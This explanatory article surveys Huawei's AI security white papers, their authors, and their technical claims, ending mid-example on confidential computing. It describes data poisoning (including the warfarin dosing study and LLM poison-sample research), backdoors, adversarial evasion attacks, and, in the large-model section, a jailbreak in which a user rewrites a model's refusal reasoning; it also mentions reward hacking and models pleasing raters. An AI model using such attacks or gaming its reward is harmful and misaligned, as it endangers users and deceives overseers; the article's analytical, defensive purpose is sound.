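# Huawei's white papers on AI security and trustworthy AI, and the people behind them

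## The papers and who wrote them

Huawei Technologies is a company based in Shenzhen, China, that makes telecommunications networks, phones, and the chips and software that run AI models. Since 2018 it has published several white papers under its name on the risks of AI. Papers of this kind are part technical survey and part policy statement, and they usually include some advertising.

Huawei wrote two of the papers alone. Huawei's *AI Security White Paper* (October 2018) covers attacks on machine-learning models. Huawei's *Thinking Ahead About AI Security and Privacy Protection* (2019), published eleven months later, is mostly about governance, particularly which company or person in the chain should be responsible for what. The later papers are joint work. Huawei is one of twelve bodies behind China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* ("AI Security Governance White Paper", 2025), whose lead author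 is the state-owned telephone operator's research institute. Huawei also joined a group around another operator, China Telecom, that wrote about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025), a news notice, describes that paper.

| Date | Title | Publisher | Named authors |
|---|---|---|---|
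| October 2018 | *AI Security White Paper* | Huawei | None |
| September 2019 | *Thinking Ahead About AI Security and Privacy Protection* | Huawei | Two departments: the GSPO Office and Shield Lab |
| July 2025 | *AI Security Governance White Paper (2025)* | China Unicom, Huawei and ten others | 64 people, without their employers |
| September 2025 | *White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* | China Telecom, Huawei and others | Gu Dawu, co-chief editor, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University |

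Huawei dates the first of these to 1 October 2018 in its online list of security white papers. The list also includes a later paper, *Security for AI Systems*, from 18 September 2024, but omits the 2019 paper. On 18 September 2025, Huawei (2025) issued its own technical white paper on the security of computing infrastructure, which opens with the problem of keeping data private when AI runs in the cloud. Its date could lead readers to confuse it with the China Telecom paper on agents, which is a separate document.

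### Papers with nearly the same name

In 2018 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, also published a paper whose title translates as "AI Security White Paper", so it is easy to confuse with Huawei's. Readers outside China may well have seen CAICT's paper first, through the excerpts in *Translation* (2019) by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. The two papers are quite different in scope. CAICT's starts with public fears about AI, from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, while Huawei's starts with malware detection and corrupted inputs.

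A third paper, a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, came from CAICT and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD.com. It is sometimes grouped with the other two, but it isn't evidence of Huawei's views. Huawei also uses the phrase "trustworthy AI", for AI that is secure, explainable, traceable and protective of privacy.

### What 安全 means

The Chinese word in all these titles is 安全 (*ānquán*). It covers both security, which is protection against somebody who means harm, and safety, which includes freedom from accidents. English translators have to choose between the two.

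Huawei's translators rendered 安全 as both "security" and "safe" in the 2018 paper. The Chinese title, *AI安全白皮书*, became "AI Security White Paper", while the heading of the last chapter became "Collaborating for a Safe and Smart Future". Near the end, both editions cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about accidents that involve no attacker, such as an AI system causing damage as a side effect of its task or finding a way to collect its reward without doing the job. The Chinese edition calls these problems 安全挑战, which is natural Chinese, but the English edition's "security challenges" makes them sound like more of the hacking that the rest of the paper covers.

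Other translators have had the same difficulty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese standards document as *AI Security Standardization White Paper (2019)* and added a translator's note on the word "security". The English title of Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for Chinese AI companies, translates the single word 安全 as "Security and Safety". In Huawei's English papers, "AI security" mostly has the narrower sense, but a single use of the word is weak evidence of which risks the writers had in mind.

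### How firmly each paper can be tied to its authors

Huawei's *AI Security White Paper* (2018) lists no author, editor or department in either its English or its Chinese edition. The last page has a copyright line, the company's address and a telephone number. Huawei's summary of the paper, which invited readers to a security session at the company's annual conference on 11 October, is also unsigned. Technical writers often reveal who they are by citing their own work, but the paper's twenty references include no Huawei research.

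There is no direct evidence of who drafted the 2018 text, but there are some hints about what sort of people they were. The English version looks like a translation, since it gives a "billion-dollar market" for home robots where the Chinese has a hundred billion dollars. The Chinese summary is also more inward-looking. In it, Huawei's own AI security has a long way to go and the next job is to study how the company's product lines use AI, whereas the English summary has "the industry" in place of Huawei and "business models" in place of product lines. The October summary also mentions that Huawei already uses a detection technique based on mutation testing, a software engineering method in which testers make small changes to a program, or here to a model, and see how its behaviour shifts. All this would fit a research team that works closely with product developers. The obvious candidate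 is Shield Lab, a security research laboratory inside Huawei's central research organisation, the 2012 Laboratories, because its name is on the next paper. That is a guess, and it is safest to treat the 2018 text as a company statement with unknown authors.

The 2019 paper's authorship is clearer. Its cover lists two departments: the GSPO Office, which works for Huawei's Global Cyber Security and Privacy Officer, and Shield Lab. Huawei doesn't explain how they split the work. The Office may have written the chapters on policy and responsibility while the lab supplied the list of technical defences, but nothing in the document confirms this. Neither paper commits Huawei to much. The company offers the first "for reference purpose only" and disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of the second.

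The July 2025 paper, by contrast, lists many names. China Unicom credits its own research institute as lead writer and eleven other bodies as joint writers. Huawei is listed first among the eleven, which also include the search company Baidu, the security firms 360 and Qi An Xin, the research arm of a Beijing carmaker and three universities. The paper then names 18 people as overall planners and 46 as members of the editorial board. It says the order implies no ranking and gives no affiliations, so a reader can't tell from the list which of the 64 work for Huawei. Some of the framework comes from a 2024 paper on AI's "endogenous", or built-in, security. The part that belongs most clearly to Huawei is a case study of its own product for protecting inference data and knowledge bases. Huawei also put its name to the rest, but that is weaker evidence of what its staff think.

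The September 2025 paper needs at least as much caution. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists China Telecom first, then the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry), then Huawei, the journal *Information Security Research*, Ant Group, two universities and unnamed "other partners". Its notice names only two people, Gu Dawu and Wang Shuo, both computer scientists at the university. Huawei may have drafted as much as a chapter or contributed only its logo.

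### The officer, the office and the laboratory

Huawei describes its chain of command for security and privacy in the 2019 paper. The Global Cyber Security and User Privacy Protection Committee is the company's highest body in this area. The Global Cyber Security and Privacy Officer (GSPO) sits on the committee and reports directly to the chief executive. The officer develops strategy and oversees the security and privacy staff in research, supply chain, sales, engineering delivery and technical service.

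The GSPO also has something close to a veto. Two officers must approve privacy decisions in businesses that Huawei considers high-risk. The paper's example is HiAI, the company's AI platform for phones and other devices, which needs the consent of both the GSPO and the chief legal officer before deployment. Huawei doesn't disclose how often either of them has refused.

John Suffolk was GSPO while the 2019 paper was being prepared, and was responsible for convincing Western governments about Huawei's equipment. He answered questions from a House of Commons committee under that title in June 2019, and very probably held the post in October 2018 too, though the 2018 paper doesn't mention him. According to an undated World Economic Forum profile, *John Suffolk*, he had earlier been the British government's chief information officer and chief information security officer, and had served three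 prime ministers.

Sean Yang presented the 2019 paper. Huawei (2019), the company's announcement from Shanghai on 19 September, identifies him as director of the Global Cyber Security and Privacy Office. That is a different job from Global Cyber Security and Privacy Officer (GSPO), and the similar names have caused some confusion. The World Economic Forum's undated *Sean Yang* also lists him as director. Yang later succeeded Suffolk as GSPO, but it is unclear when, or who holds either job in late 2026. Yargin Xiao, who joined Huawei in 2002, is another senior figure in the same field. MWC Barcelona's *Yargin Xiao*, a speaker's biography for the telecoms trade fair, describes him as vice president of the cybersecurity and privacy department and head of the laboratory that independently checks Huawei's products, but not as GSPO.

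Bao Feng spoke at the same Shanghai session, as director of Shield Lab. He is a cryptographer who came to Huawei from the Institute for Infocomm Research, a government laboratory in Singapore. He and Yang are the two people most closely connected to the 2019 paper in the public record. Neither has a byline on it, and the connection is only that they ran, or spoke for, the departments named on its cover.

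### The dispute over Huawei's own trustworthiness

Huawei began publishing on AI security while several governments were asking whether the company itself was a security risk. In August 2018 Australia effectively shut Huawei out of its 5G networks, and a new US law stopped federal agencies from buying its equipment. British specialists had been examining Huawei's products since 2010 at a centre near Oxford that the company paid for. The centre's oversight board, led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported in July 2018 that it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. In March 2019 it reported further serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and no material progress on the old ones. The National Cyber Security Centre did not think the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. They looked like the result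 of poor engineering, which can still leave a network open to any capable attacker. American restrictions have continued. In the summer of 2026 ChinaAET (2026), a Chinese electronics trade outlet, reported a US rule against selling devices that contain key hardware from Huawei or its rival ZTE.

Huawei rejects the suspicion. In the 2019 paper it calls itself "probably the most open, most evaluated and transparent company in the world" and promises never to accept a request to use its products for malicious purposes, saying it "would rather close the business". It commits US$2 billion over five years to better and more secure products, and reports security agreements with more than 3,400 suppliers. In March 2019 it also opened a transparency centre in Brussels, where customers and officials can examine its products. The claim about evaluation has some basis. Huawei's Nordic competitors, Ericsson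 and Nokia, had no British centre of this kind examining their code, so the board's reports are no evidence that their code was any better. The US$2 billion is weaker evidence, because it is for network and computing infrastructure in general, with no set share for AI, and because it measures effort, whereas the British complaint was about results. When the oversight board wrote its 2019 report, it knew of Huawei's plan but had seen nothing to make it confident that the company could carry it out.

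## The 2018 position: protect the model from attackers

In its 2018 paper, Huawei starts from a difference between neural networks and ordinary software. A programmer who learns of a security flaw in a web server can find the mistake in the source code and correct it. A neural network instead consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the answers are right. The engineers who trained it generally can't explain why a given input leads to a given answer. Huawei calls this lack of explainability the "root cause" of security weaknesses in machine learning.

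The thesis is most convincing as a claim about defence. Engineers who don't know how a model reaches its answers can block attacks they have already seen, but they can't tell what they have missed. More testing only partly helps, because no set of tests covers every input the model will receive. Huawei therefore wants three layers of protection: defences against known attacks, models that people can test, verify and explain, and a surrounding system that limits the damage when the model is still wrong.

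### Five challenges and four attacks

Huawei lists five challenges for designers. The code and chips under an AI system may contain vulnerabilities (software and hardware security). Attackers may tamper with data during training or when the model is in use (data integrity). They may also be able to clone a model (model confidentiality) or learn private facts about the people whose data trained it (data privacy) by asking it enough questions. The fifth challenge, robustness, is the closest to an ordinary accident because it arises from training data that rarely covers every unusual case, but Huawei still focuses on models misjudging inputs that somebody has doctored.

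In an evasion attack, one of the four, the attacker alters the model's input rather than the model itself. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Marks on a real road sign can have the same effect. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters. They can query the model many times, train a substitute on its outputs and build adversarial examples against the substitute, which often fool the original too, a property called transfer.

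In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data. Huawei's example is an intrusion detector that keeps learning from network traffic, some of which the intruder can supply. A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in the model itself. The model works normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular pattern in an image. Huawei thinks most backdoors get in while a model is being produced or delivered, so they mainly endanger people who use models made by others. Model extraction means reconstructing a model, or its training data, from the model's answers. The thief gains something expensive and can use a copied model to prepare evasion attacks.

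### The warfarin study

To show the danger of data poisoning, Huawei cites *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), which found that 8% malicious training data changed a model's recommended drug doses by 75% for half of the patients.

The drug was warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies a good deal between patients. The researchers had a dataset of 5,700 patients, with demographic and genetic information and other medicines taken. They used 1,400 records, split into thirds for training, validation and testing, then added false records to the training data and retrained. The attacker's task has one optimisation inside another:

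$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the real training data, $D_p$ is the set of false records, and $\theta^*$ is the model that ordinary training produces from both. The attacker chooses the false records so that this model makes the largest possible error $W$ on real data $D'$. In practice, the algorithm adjusts the values in the false records step by step in whichever direction raises the error, retraining the model as it goes. The values must stay within the range of the real data, so no single entry looks absurd.

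When 20% of the training set was false, one of the models changed the dose by 139% for half of the patients and by 359% for a tenth of them. At 8%, or only about 40 false records, the change was 75.06% for half of the patients, so Huawei reports the result correctly.

But Huawei doesn't mention that these models were linear regressions, which multiply each fact about a patient by a weight and add up the results. Anyone can read the weights, so these are among the most explainable models in statistics. Poisoning ruined them anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that lack of explainability is the root cause.

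Huawei also omits the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed in the same paper. Their method, TRIM, fits a model, sets aside the records that fit it worst, and repeats. It kept the error within 1% of that of unpoisoned models. Older statistical methods did much worse. In one case, Huber regression, which gives outliers less influence, produced more than three times the error of a model with no defence. Huawei advises using "regression analysis" with different loss functions to find abnormal values, which is loose enough to cover both TRIM and Huber regression.

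Later research on warfarin measured how many patients would get an acceptable dose, which is closer to what a doctor would care about. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that poisoning 2% of the samples cut this number by up to 22%, and that a defence called iTrim reduced the harm.

The percentage of training data that is poisoned may be the wrong measure of the threat to large language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Nearly the same number of poisoned documents worked on all of them, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Further training on clean data weakened the attack somewhat. If the pattern continues at larger sizes, the share of the data an attacker needs to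 poison will keep shrinking as training sets grow.

Poisoning has also spread beyond training. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes tests on three AI research systems that search for data and draw conclusions from it. The systems retrieved a planted dataset in 84% of runs, and in about half of all runs they gave the false conclusion with no caveat. When they avoided the false conclusion, it was often because a poor search had missed the dataset, and much less often because they had recognised it as bad. Filtering the training data, the first poisoning defence on Huawei's list, would not prevent this, because the bad data arrives after training.

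### The first layer: defences against known attacks

Huawei lists thirteen techniques for its first layer.

| Attack | Defences |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Network distillation; adversarial training (adding adversarial examples to the training data); detectors for altered inputs; input reconstruction (adding or removing noise); formal verification |
| Poisoning | Filtering training data; regression analysis; combining models trained on different data |
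| Backdoor | Filtering inputs that may contain the trigger; pruning neurons that normal operation doesn't need |
| Extraction | PATE (models trained on separate data vote on the answers that train a "student" model); differential privacy (adding noise to protect individual records); watermarks that help to prove theft afterwards |

Huawei warns that the evasion defences suit only particular situations and can't stop every adversarial example. But the first defence on its list had already been broken when Huawei recommended it.

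Network distillation trains one network, then uses its output probabilities as the training labels for a second. The defensive version softens those probabilities with a "temperature" $T$. A network produces a raw score $z_i$ for each possible label $i$, and converts the scores into probabilities like this:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high $T$ spreads probability across the labels. The defender trains the network at, say, $T = 100$ and then runs it at $T = 1$. In early results, the success rate of known attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

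Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why the old attacks failed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Training at a high temperature makes the raw scores roughly a hundred times larger. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are then so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient, which attackers follow to find a useful change, rounds to zero. The adversarial examples still existed, but the old attacks could not find them. Carlini and Wagner wrote attacks that used the raw scores directly and succeeded every time.

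Huawei knew of this attack. In the chapter on evasion, it says Carlini's attack had a 100% success rate and got past most defences. Three pages later it recommends distillation for reducing the success of "specific attacks". That claim is accurate, but Huawei doesn't connect it to Carlini's result. Huawei also lists detection as a defence, but according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), Carlini and Wagner's attack had bypassed ten detection methods.

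Defences against poisoning and backdoors have multiplied since then. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them by whether they act before, during or after training. Those that act after training need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access and so depends on the supplier to check the model.

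### The second layer: is opacity the root cause?

The second layer is supposed to protect against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Huawei wants extensive testing, with filters before and after the model. It also wants proof that the output stays within set limits for a defined range of inputs, although it admits that such verification is slow and can't cover every case. Most of all, it wants engineers to be able to explain how models reach their decisions. They should understand the training data, build models that combine neural networks with more traditional statistics, and analyse finished models with tools such as LIME, which estimates which parts of an input drove a decision. Huawei expects this to expose blind spots and to let a bank confirm that its estimate of a customer's ability to repay doesn't depend on gender or race.

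Explanation is useful for the bank whether or not it stops attackers. The claim about the root cause needs more support than that, and a year later Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) presented serious evidence against it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which traced adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any pattern that a model can measure in an input. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every input $x$. Many patterns in photographs are useful but not robust, and people can't see them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier uses these fragile patterns along with visible ones such as ears and tails.

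In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on pictures that looked completely mislabelled. They altered each picture imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then gave it that class as its label, so that a person might see a dog marked "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where guessing would score 10% and normal training 95.3%. In a harder version, where relying on the visible content would systematically give the wrong answer, it still scored 43.7%. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained real information about the new classes. In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the images to keep mainly robust features, and ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust classifier.

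If this is right, explaining a model won't make it safe, because the fragile patterns are in the data and do predict the answer. Ilyas and colleagues reverse Huawei's order, arguing that no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people as long as models rely on patterns that people can't perceive. They allow that some adversarial examples have other causes.

Huawei's Chinese text gives a second "root cause" (根本原因), which is that the designers of AI algorithms generally didn't consider security threats at the outset. The English edition keeps the point but drops the label. This explanation is a better candidate, and it fits the evidence from Ilyas and colleagues quite well, since nobody had designed the training process to avoid fragile patterns.

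More recent work partly restores the case for linking explanation to security. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. They propose superposition as a possible explanation. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can combine many of these small effects to change the model's answer. The same overlap makes individual neurons hard to interpret.

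Gorton and Lewis found that small artificial networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. They had only indirect evidence for a real image classifier, because nobody can measure superposition there directly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed that superposition is enough to cause this vulnerability but isn't the only possible cause.

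So opacity and fragility may share a cause, without either causing the other. That would be encouraging for Huawei's research programme but less so for LIME, which explains an already trained network without reducing the overlap. Huawei expected adversarial training to improve accuracy as well as robustness, but Gorton and Lewis list lower accuracy on ordinary inputs among its known drawbacks.

### The third layer: a dose passes through the architecture

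The third layer doesn't depend on solving these problems. Huawei accepts that few AI systems will be right every time, and considers how the rest of the system should handle their mistakes. Its two examples are a car that has to brake, turn or accelerate, and a medical system that recommends a drug. The design suits the medical system better, because a patient can usually wait for a doctor, while a driver has little time to take over a fast-moving car.

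Suppose a hospital uses a warfarin model inside Huawei's architecture, and the model proposes a weekly dose. Isolation keeps the model away from the prescription system, so its proposal goes as a suggestion to a separate decision module, which accepts only authorised suggestions. For detection, a monitor estimates the current risk of attack, and if the risk is high, the module rejects the suggestion and hands control to a person. The failsafe checks how certain the model is. Below a set threshold, the system falls back on fixed rules or manual work, or in Huawei's words replies "Consult the doctor". Redundancy adds further models, so that one model's mistake doesn't determine the dose, and checks whether related data still agree.

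This is sensible engineering and the strongest part of the paper. Huawei returned to the fallback idea in 2019. How much protection it gives depends on the attack. In the warfarin study, the median dose before poisoning was 30 mg a week. A 75% increase brings that to 52.5 mg, the same dose that marked the top tenth of patients in the unpoisoned model. A fixed rule against unusually large doses would probably allow it, but a check against the patient's own history might catch it.

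The certainty threshold has a similar gap. It catches inputs that the model labels with low certainty, but an attack can also produce a wrong label with high certainty. Carlini and Wagner's attack includes a setting for how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others, so an attacker who suspects a threshold can aim above it, though this presumably makes the change to the input more visible.

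Redundancy depends on the models failing at different times. Suppose, again as an illustration, that three models vote and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%, a large improvement. If half of each model's errors are common to all three, the figure is about 5.8%. If one attack fools all three whenever it fools any, it is back to 10%, and the hospital has paid for two extra models and gained nothing.

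Huawei warns that attacks have "strong transferability" between models, yet it claims that using several models together largely reduces the chance of a single attack compromising the whole system. It also describes transfer as happening when two models have the same training data, but attacks can transfer without shared data too. Carlini and Wagner trained two models on separate halves of a dataset of handwritten digits, and their high-confidence adversarial examples transferred nearly 100% of the time. Stevinson and colleagues found in artificial networks that transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models' internal arrangement of features became more alike. Redundancy can work, but the designer has to make the models different inside and measure whether they fail together, because buying them from three suppliers doesn't guarantee that they differ.

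### Three sentences on accidents

Right after discussing redundancy, Huawei devotes three sentences to a different kind of danger. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) and names three of the paper's five accident problems: side effects, reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the job) and safe exploration (learning by trial without trying anything disastrous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket). In Huawei's Chinese edition, reward hacking is "profit-seeking behaviour" (趋利行为) and safe exploration is something like "safe expansion" (安全拓展), so a Chinese reader might not recognise either idea.

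Huawei's only response to these problems is to recommend fundamental research. None of the thirteen techniques is aimed at them, although isolation and human control could limit the damage from a misbehaving system whatever the cause. Huawei leaves out two other problems, including the one that would have been most useful to it. Amodei and colleagues warn that a model may be confidently wrong about data unlike its training data, and they give the example of a medical diagnosis so confident that nobody flags it for a human to check. This could happen without an attacker, and Huawei's "Consult the doctor" message would never appear.

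## The later position: divide responsibility and secure every layer

Huawei's 2019 paper shifts the focus from attacks to who should prevent harm from AI. It still covers attackers and drug doses distorted by poisoned data, but under only one of its three headings, technical reliability. That heading also covers models that nobody can explain. Huawei's example is cancer-screening software that may be very accurate, but whose results doctors accept only about half the time because they see no reasoning behind them.

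The second heading, societal applications, covers misuse, bad data and incompetence. Its examples include fraudsters who clone a voice for a telephone scam, a credit-scoring system that marks down immigrants who speak poor English, and face recognition software that matches government officials to criminals' mug shots because somebody chose the wrong settings. The third heading covers legal problems. A self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and no law clearly set out who was responsible. Most of these cases involve no attack on a model, which makes the paper much broader than its predecessor.

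Huawei then sets seven governance objectives. An AI system should be secure and stay under control, its workings should be open and traceable, and it should treat people fairly and protect their privacy. The companies and people involved must manage data well and have the necessary competence. The last objective, "deployment objective assurance", means that a system serves its intended purpose lawfully and without misuse. Competence requires the supplier to specify what people need to know to run the system safely, and whoever builds on it or deploys it to meet that standard. For Huawei, fairness includes being able to challenge an AI system's decision and seek an effective remedy.

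### Five levels of capability

Huawei sorts AI applications into five levels. Each level needs its own safeguards plus those of all the levels below it, so only applications at the top level need every safeguard.

| Level | Safeguard it adds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data analysis | Controlled data sharing | Adding noise to protect individuals; learning from encrypted data; filtering out poisoned records |
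| 2. Description or diagnosis | Protection of the model | Adversarial training; theft detection; isolated processor areas |
| 3. Prediction | Explainable results | Models simple enough to read; tools that explain a finished model |
| 4. Assisted decision | Traceability | Labels that reveal tampering with data; signatures and watermarks that identify a model |
| 5. Automated decision or action | Continuous adaptation to changing conditions | Several models that check each other; fallback to fixed rules when certainty is low |

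The scale measures how much the machine does by itself, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. An automatic film recommender would rank at the top, above software that marks possible tumours for a doctor. The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems by use and treats AI in medical devices as high-risk. Huawei's Ambrose Tang summarised those rules in a 2025 presentation. Tang is a deputy managing director and chief cyber security and privacy officer, apparently a regional post rather than the GSPO's.

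It isn't even clear which level a hospital's diagnosis system belongs to. On a literal reading it belongs at level two, where the supplier must protect the model but needn't explain its results. Huawei probably means "diagnosis" in the data analyst's sense of working out why something happened. A system that advises doctors would then be at level four and would need explanations and traceability. It still wouldn't need a fallback for cases where the model is uncertain. Huawei now requires one only at level five, although in 2018 it used a medical system to illustrate the idea.

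### The shared responsibility model in a hospital

Huawei's main proposal is a "shared responsibility model", in which each participant has its own duties. Huawei gives no worked example, but a hospital might buy a system for finding tumours in chest scans that a software company built on Huawei's chips and software.

Lawmakers must write laws and standards that make everyone's duties clear. The data collector, perhaps a company that gathers old scans from several hospitals, must obtain them lawfully, respect the patients' rights over them, and look after their quality and security. Huawei, as the full-stack provider, is responsible for the chips, the framework that runs the model, the defensive components and any ready-made model it supplies, which should be explainable, traceable and robust. The application developer chooses or adapts a model for finding tumours and keeps it up to date.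 The hospital, as the deployer, must make sure the system does the job it was bought for and control the risks for as long as it runs. Customers, meaning whoever buys or uses the product, must follow the instructions. Everyone is responsible for privacy, data management and competence.

Suppose the hospital replaces its scanners, and the system starts to miss tumours because the new images look slightly different. The hospital should have monitored the results, the developer should have updated the model, and Huawei, if it supplied the original model, should have made it robust. All three share responsibility for the failure, but this way of dividing responsibility gives no way to decide whose share is largest or who compensates the patient.

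Huawei argues that responsibility should be divided because no single company controls the whole chain. Every AI product depends on other companies' technology, and problems can arise from the way the parts interact. This is a good argument against making the chip supplier liable for everything, since a hospital can know when its scanners change and Huawei can't.

A critic could object that this division suits Huawei, because the supplier is responsible for components, which it can test in advance, while the deployer takes on the open-ended risks of use. Huawei itself concedes that users have difficulty tracing a problem to the participant who caused it, which supports the objection. A hospital, for example, would struggle to control the risk if it couldn't tell whether the framework, the model or the scanner was at fault. Huawei partly addresses this by calling for semi-autonomous systems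 to have a recording module that stores inputs, outputs and running status, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. But it doesn't specify who may read the recording.

Patients are almost absent from the model. They neither buy nor use the system, and they appear mainly as people who authorise the use of their data. The model does not explicitly make anyone responsible for providing the remedy that Huawei promises under fairness.

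Huawei is clearer about who is responsible within the company, because its GSPO and chief legal officer both sign off high-risk privacy decisions. Under the model, the hospital doesn't have to appoint anyone comparable.

### What Huawei submitted for outside evaluation

The supplier's responsibilities include providing defensive components, and an outside laboratory has examined some of Huawei's. These are part of MindSpore, Huawei's open-source framework for training and running neural networks, and its companion library MindArmour, which generates adversarial examples and trains models to resist them. The laboratory evaluated them under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which the developer describes what the product does in a "security target" and a licensed laboratory checks the product against it.

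Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) covers only evasion attacks on image classifiers. Huawei assumes that the training data is trustworthy, that attackers can't get into the computers, and that the application developer uses MindArmour properly. So the evaluation excludes data poisoning, which Huawei had illustrated with drug doses in both its papers. Each assumption shifts a responsibility from Huawei to someone else, much as the shared responsibility model does.

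The document gives results for adversarial training against projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an image in small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error.

| Model and images | Ordinary accuracy, before → after defence | Accuracy under attack, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 98.73% → 97.86% | 11.52% → 93.93% |
| ResNet50, small photographs | 94.93% → 83.49% | 0% → 43.55% |

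The defence works well on digits. On photographs, the model still gets more than half of the attacked images wrong, and its error rate on ordinary images rises from about 5% to 16.5%. In 2018, Huawei had expected adversarial training to improve accuracy. Huawei allows a 20% tolerance, so the defence would still count as effective on attacked photographs with any accuracy above 34.84%. Huawei also lists Carlini and Wagner's attack among MindArmour's tools, but gives no figures for how well the defences resist it.

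*Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) records that MindSpore passed at EAL2+. EAL levels run from one to seven and describe how thoroughly evaluators examine a product, not how secure it is. The laboratory, SGS Brightsight in Delft, spent six weeks on testing. It repeated all of Huawei's tests, attacked protected models with adversarial examples made in other frameworks, and found no exploitable vulnerabilities. This does not contradict the poor result on photographs, because the laboratory was checking MindSpore against Huawei's stated figures.

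Huawei also helped to write the criteria for its own evaluation. It had to define its own class of requirements for attacks on AI, and MindSpore's website describes work with French and Dutch auditors on evaluation standards for AI frameworks. Somebody had to do this first, and the tests were real, but the evaluation left out a framework's main uses, which are ordinary training and ordinary use of a trained model. MindSpore's announcement was headed "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified with CC EAL2+", which could mislead a hospital. The evaluators examined tools for attacking and hardening models in general, so their findings are not evidence about a particular tumour detector.

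The first certificate is valid until April 2027, according to sec-certs' *Huawei MindSpore 1.2*. Brown (2024) reported in *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* that a later version had passed at EAL4+. That evaluation examined the same two functions more thoroughly, with the same exclusions.

### Four layers for large models

By July 2025, large language models had become the main concern. China Unicom, Huawei and their co-writers divided the subject into four layers: infrastructure, data, models and applications. A weakness in one layer makes the whole system more vulnerable.

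At the infrastructure layer, somebody with physical access to a server could open the case and read data with a probe, or get in through a debugging port. The remedies are conventional, such as guarded rooms, tamper-resistant cases and checks on the software that starts the machine. The data layer covers training and fine-tuning data, user input, and any knowledge base the model uses. The application layer includes deepfakes, emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots, and AI agents.

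The model layer still has the older problems of robustness, explainability and bias, along with the newer ones of hallucination and malicious prompts. In one attack, the user provokes a refusal and reads the model's written reasoning to learn why it refused. The user then rewrites that reasoning so that the request appears to comply with the rules.

This layer also covers content that breaches official values. China Unicom and its co-writers warn that models may produce ideological material, such as particular political positions or religious beliefs, that could cause conflict and threaten social stability. The same paragraph covers pornography, terrorism, drugs and discrimination. An earlier passage on training data uses the full official phrase, "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观). Chinese regulation requires this, and Tang's slides describe content compliance as the regulation's central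 concern. The passages are therefore good evidence of what a Chinese supplier has to deliver, but they reveal little about what worries Huawei's engineers.

The proposed remedy is alignment. Developers first filter the training data, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Finally, they add a module that intercepts harmful output. The stated aim is to bring the model's output into line with "human values", which in practice are the values in the raters' instructions. The method can teach a model to refuse requests for bomb instructions or questions about politics, and a high refusal rate doesn't show which of these it refuses. The passage on alignment also doesn't deal with models that learn to please the raters without doing what the developers wanted, although this is a form of reward hacking, which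 Huawei had mentioned in 2018.

### PMCC: computing with scrambled numbers

Huawei's own case study in the July paper is about secrecy. A company that runs a valuable model on someone else's server may encrypt the stored files, but the model has to be readable while it is running, so a dishonest administrator, or a hacker with enough access, could copy it from memory along with the users' data.

Huawei's answer is Privacy and Model Confidential Computing (PMCC), which relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in its Ascend AI chips. A TEE is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine can't read. Inside it, PMCC scrambles the model's weights and the user's data. The chip's ordinary computing cores then process the scrambled numbers quickly and still get the right result.

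A small example illustrates the principle. Take a model with weights (4, 5) and an input of (2, 3). The model multiplies them in pairs and adds:

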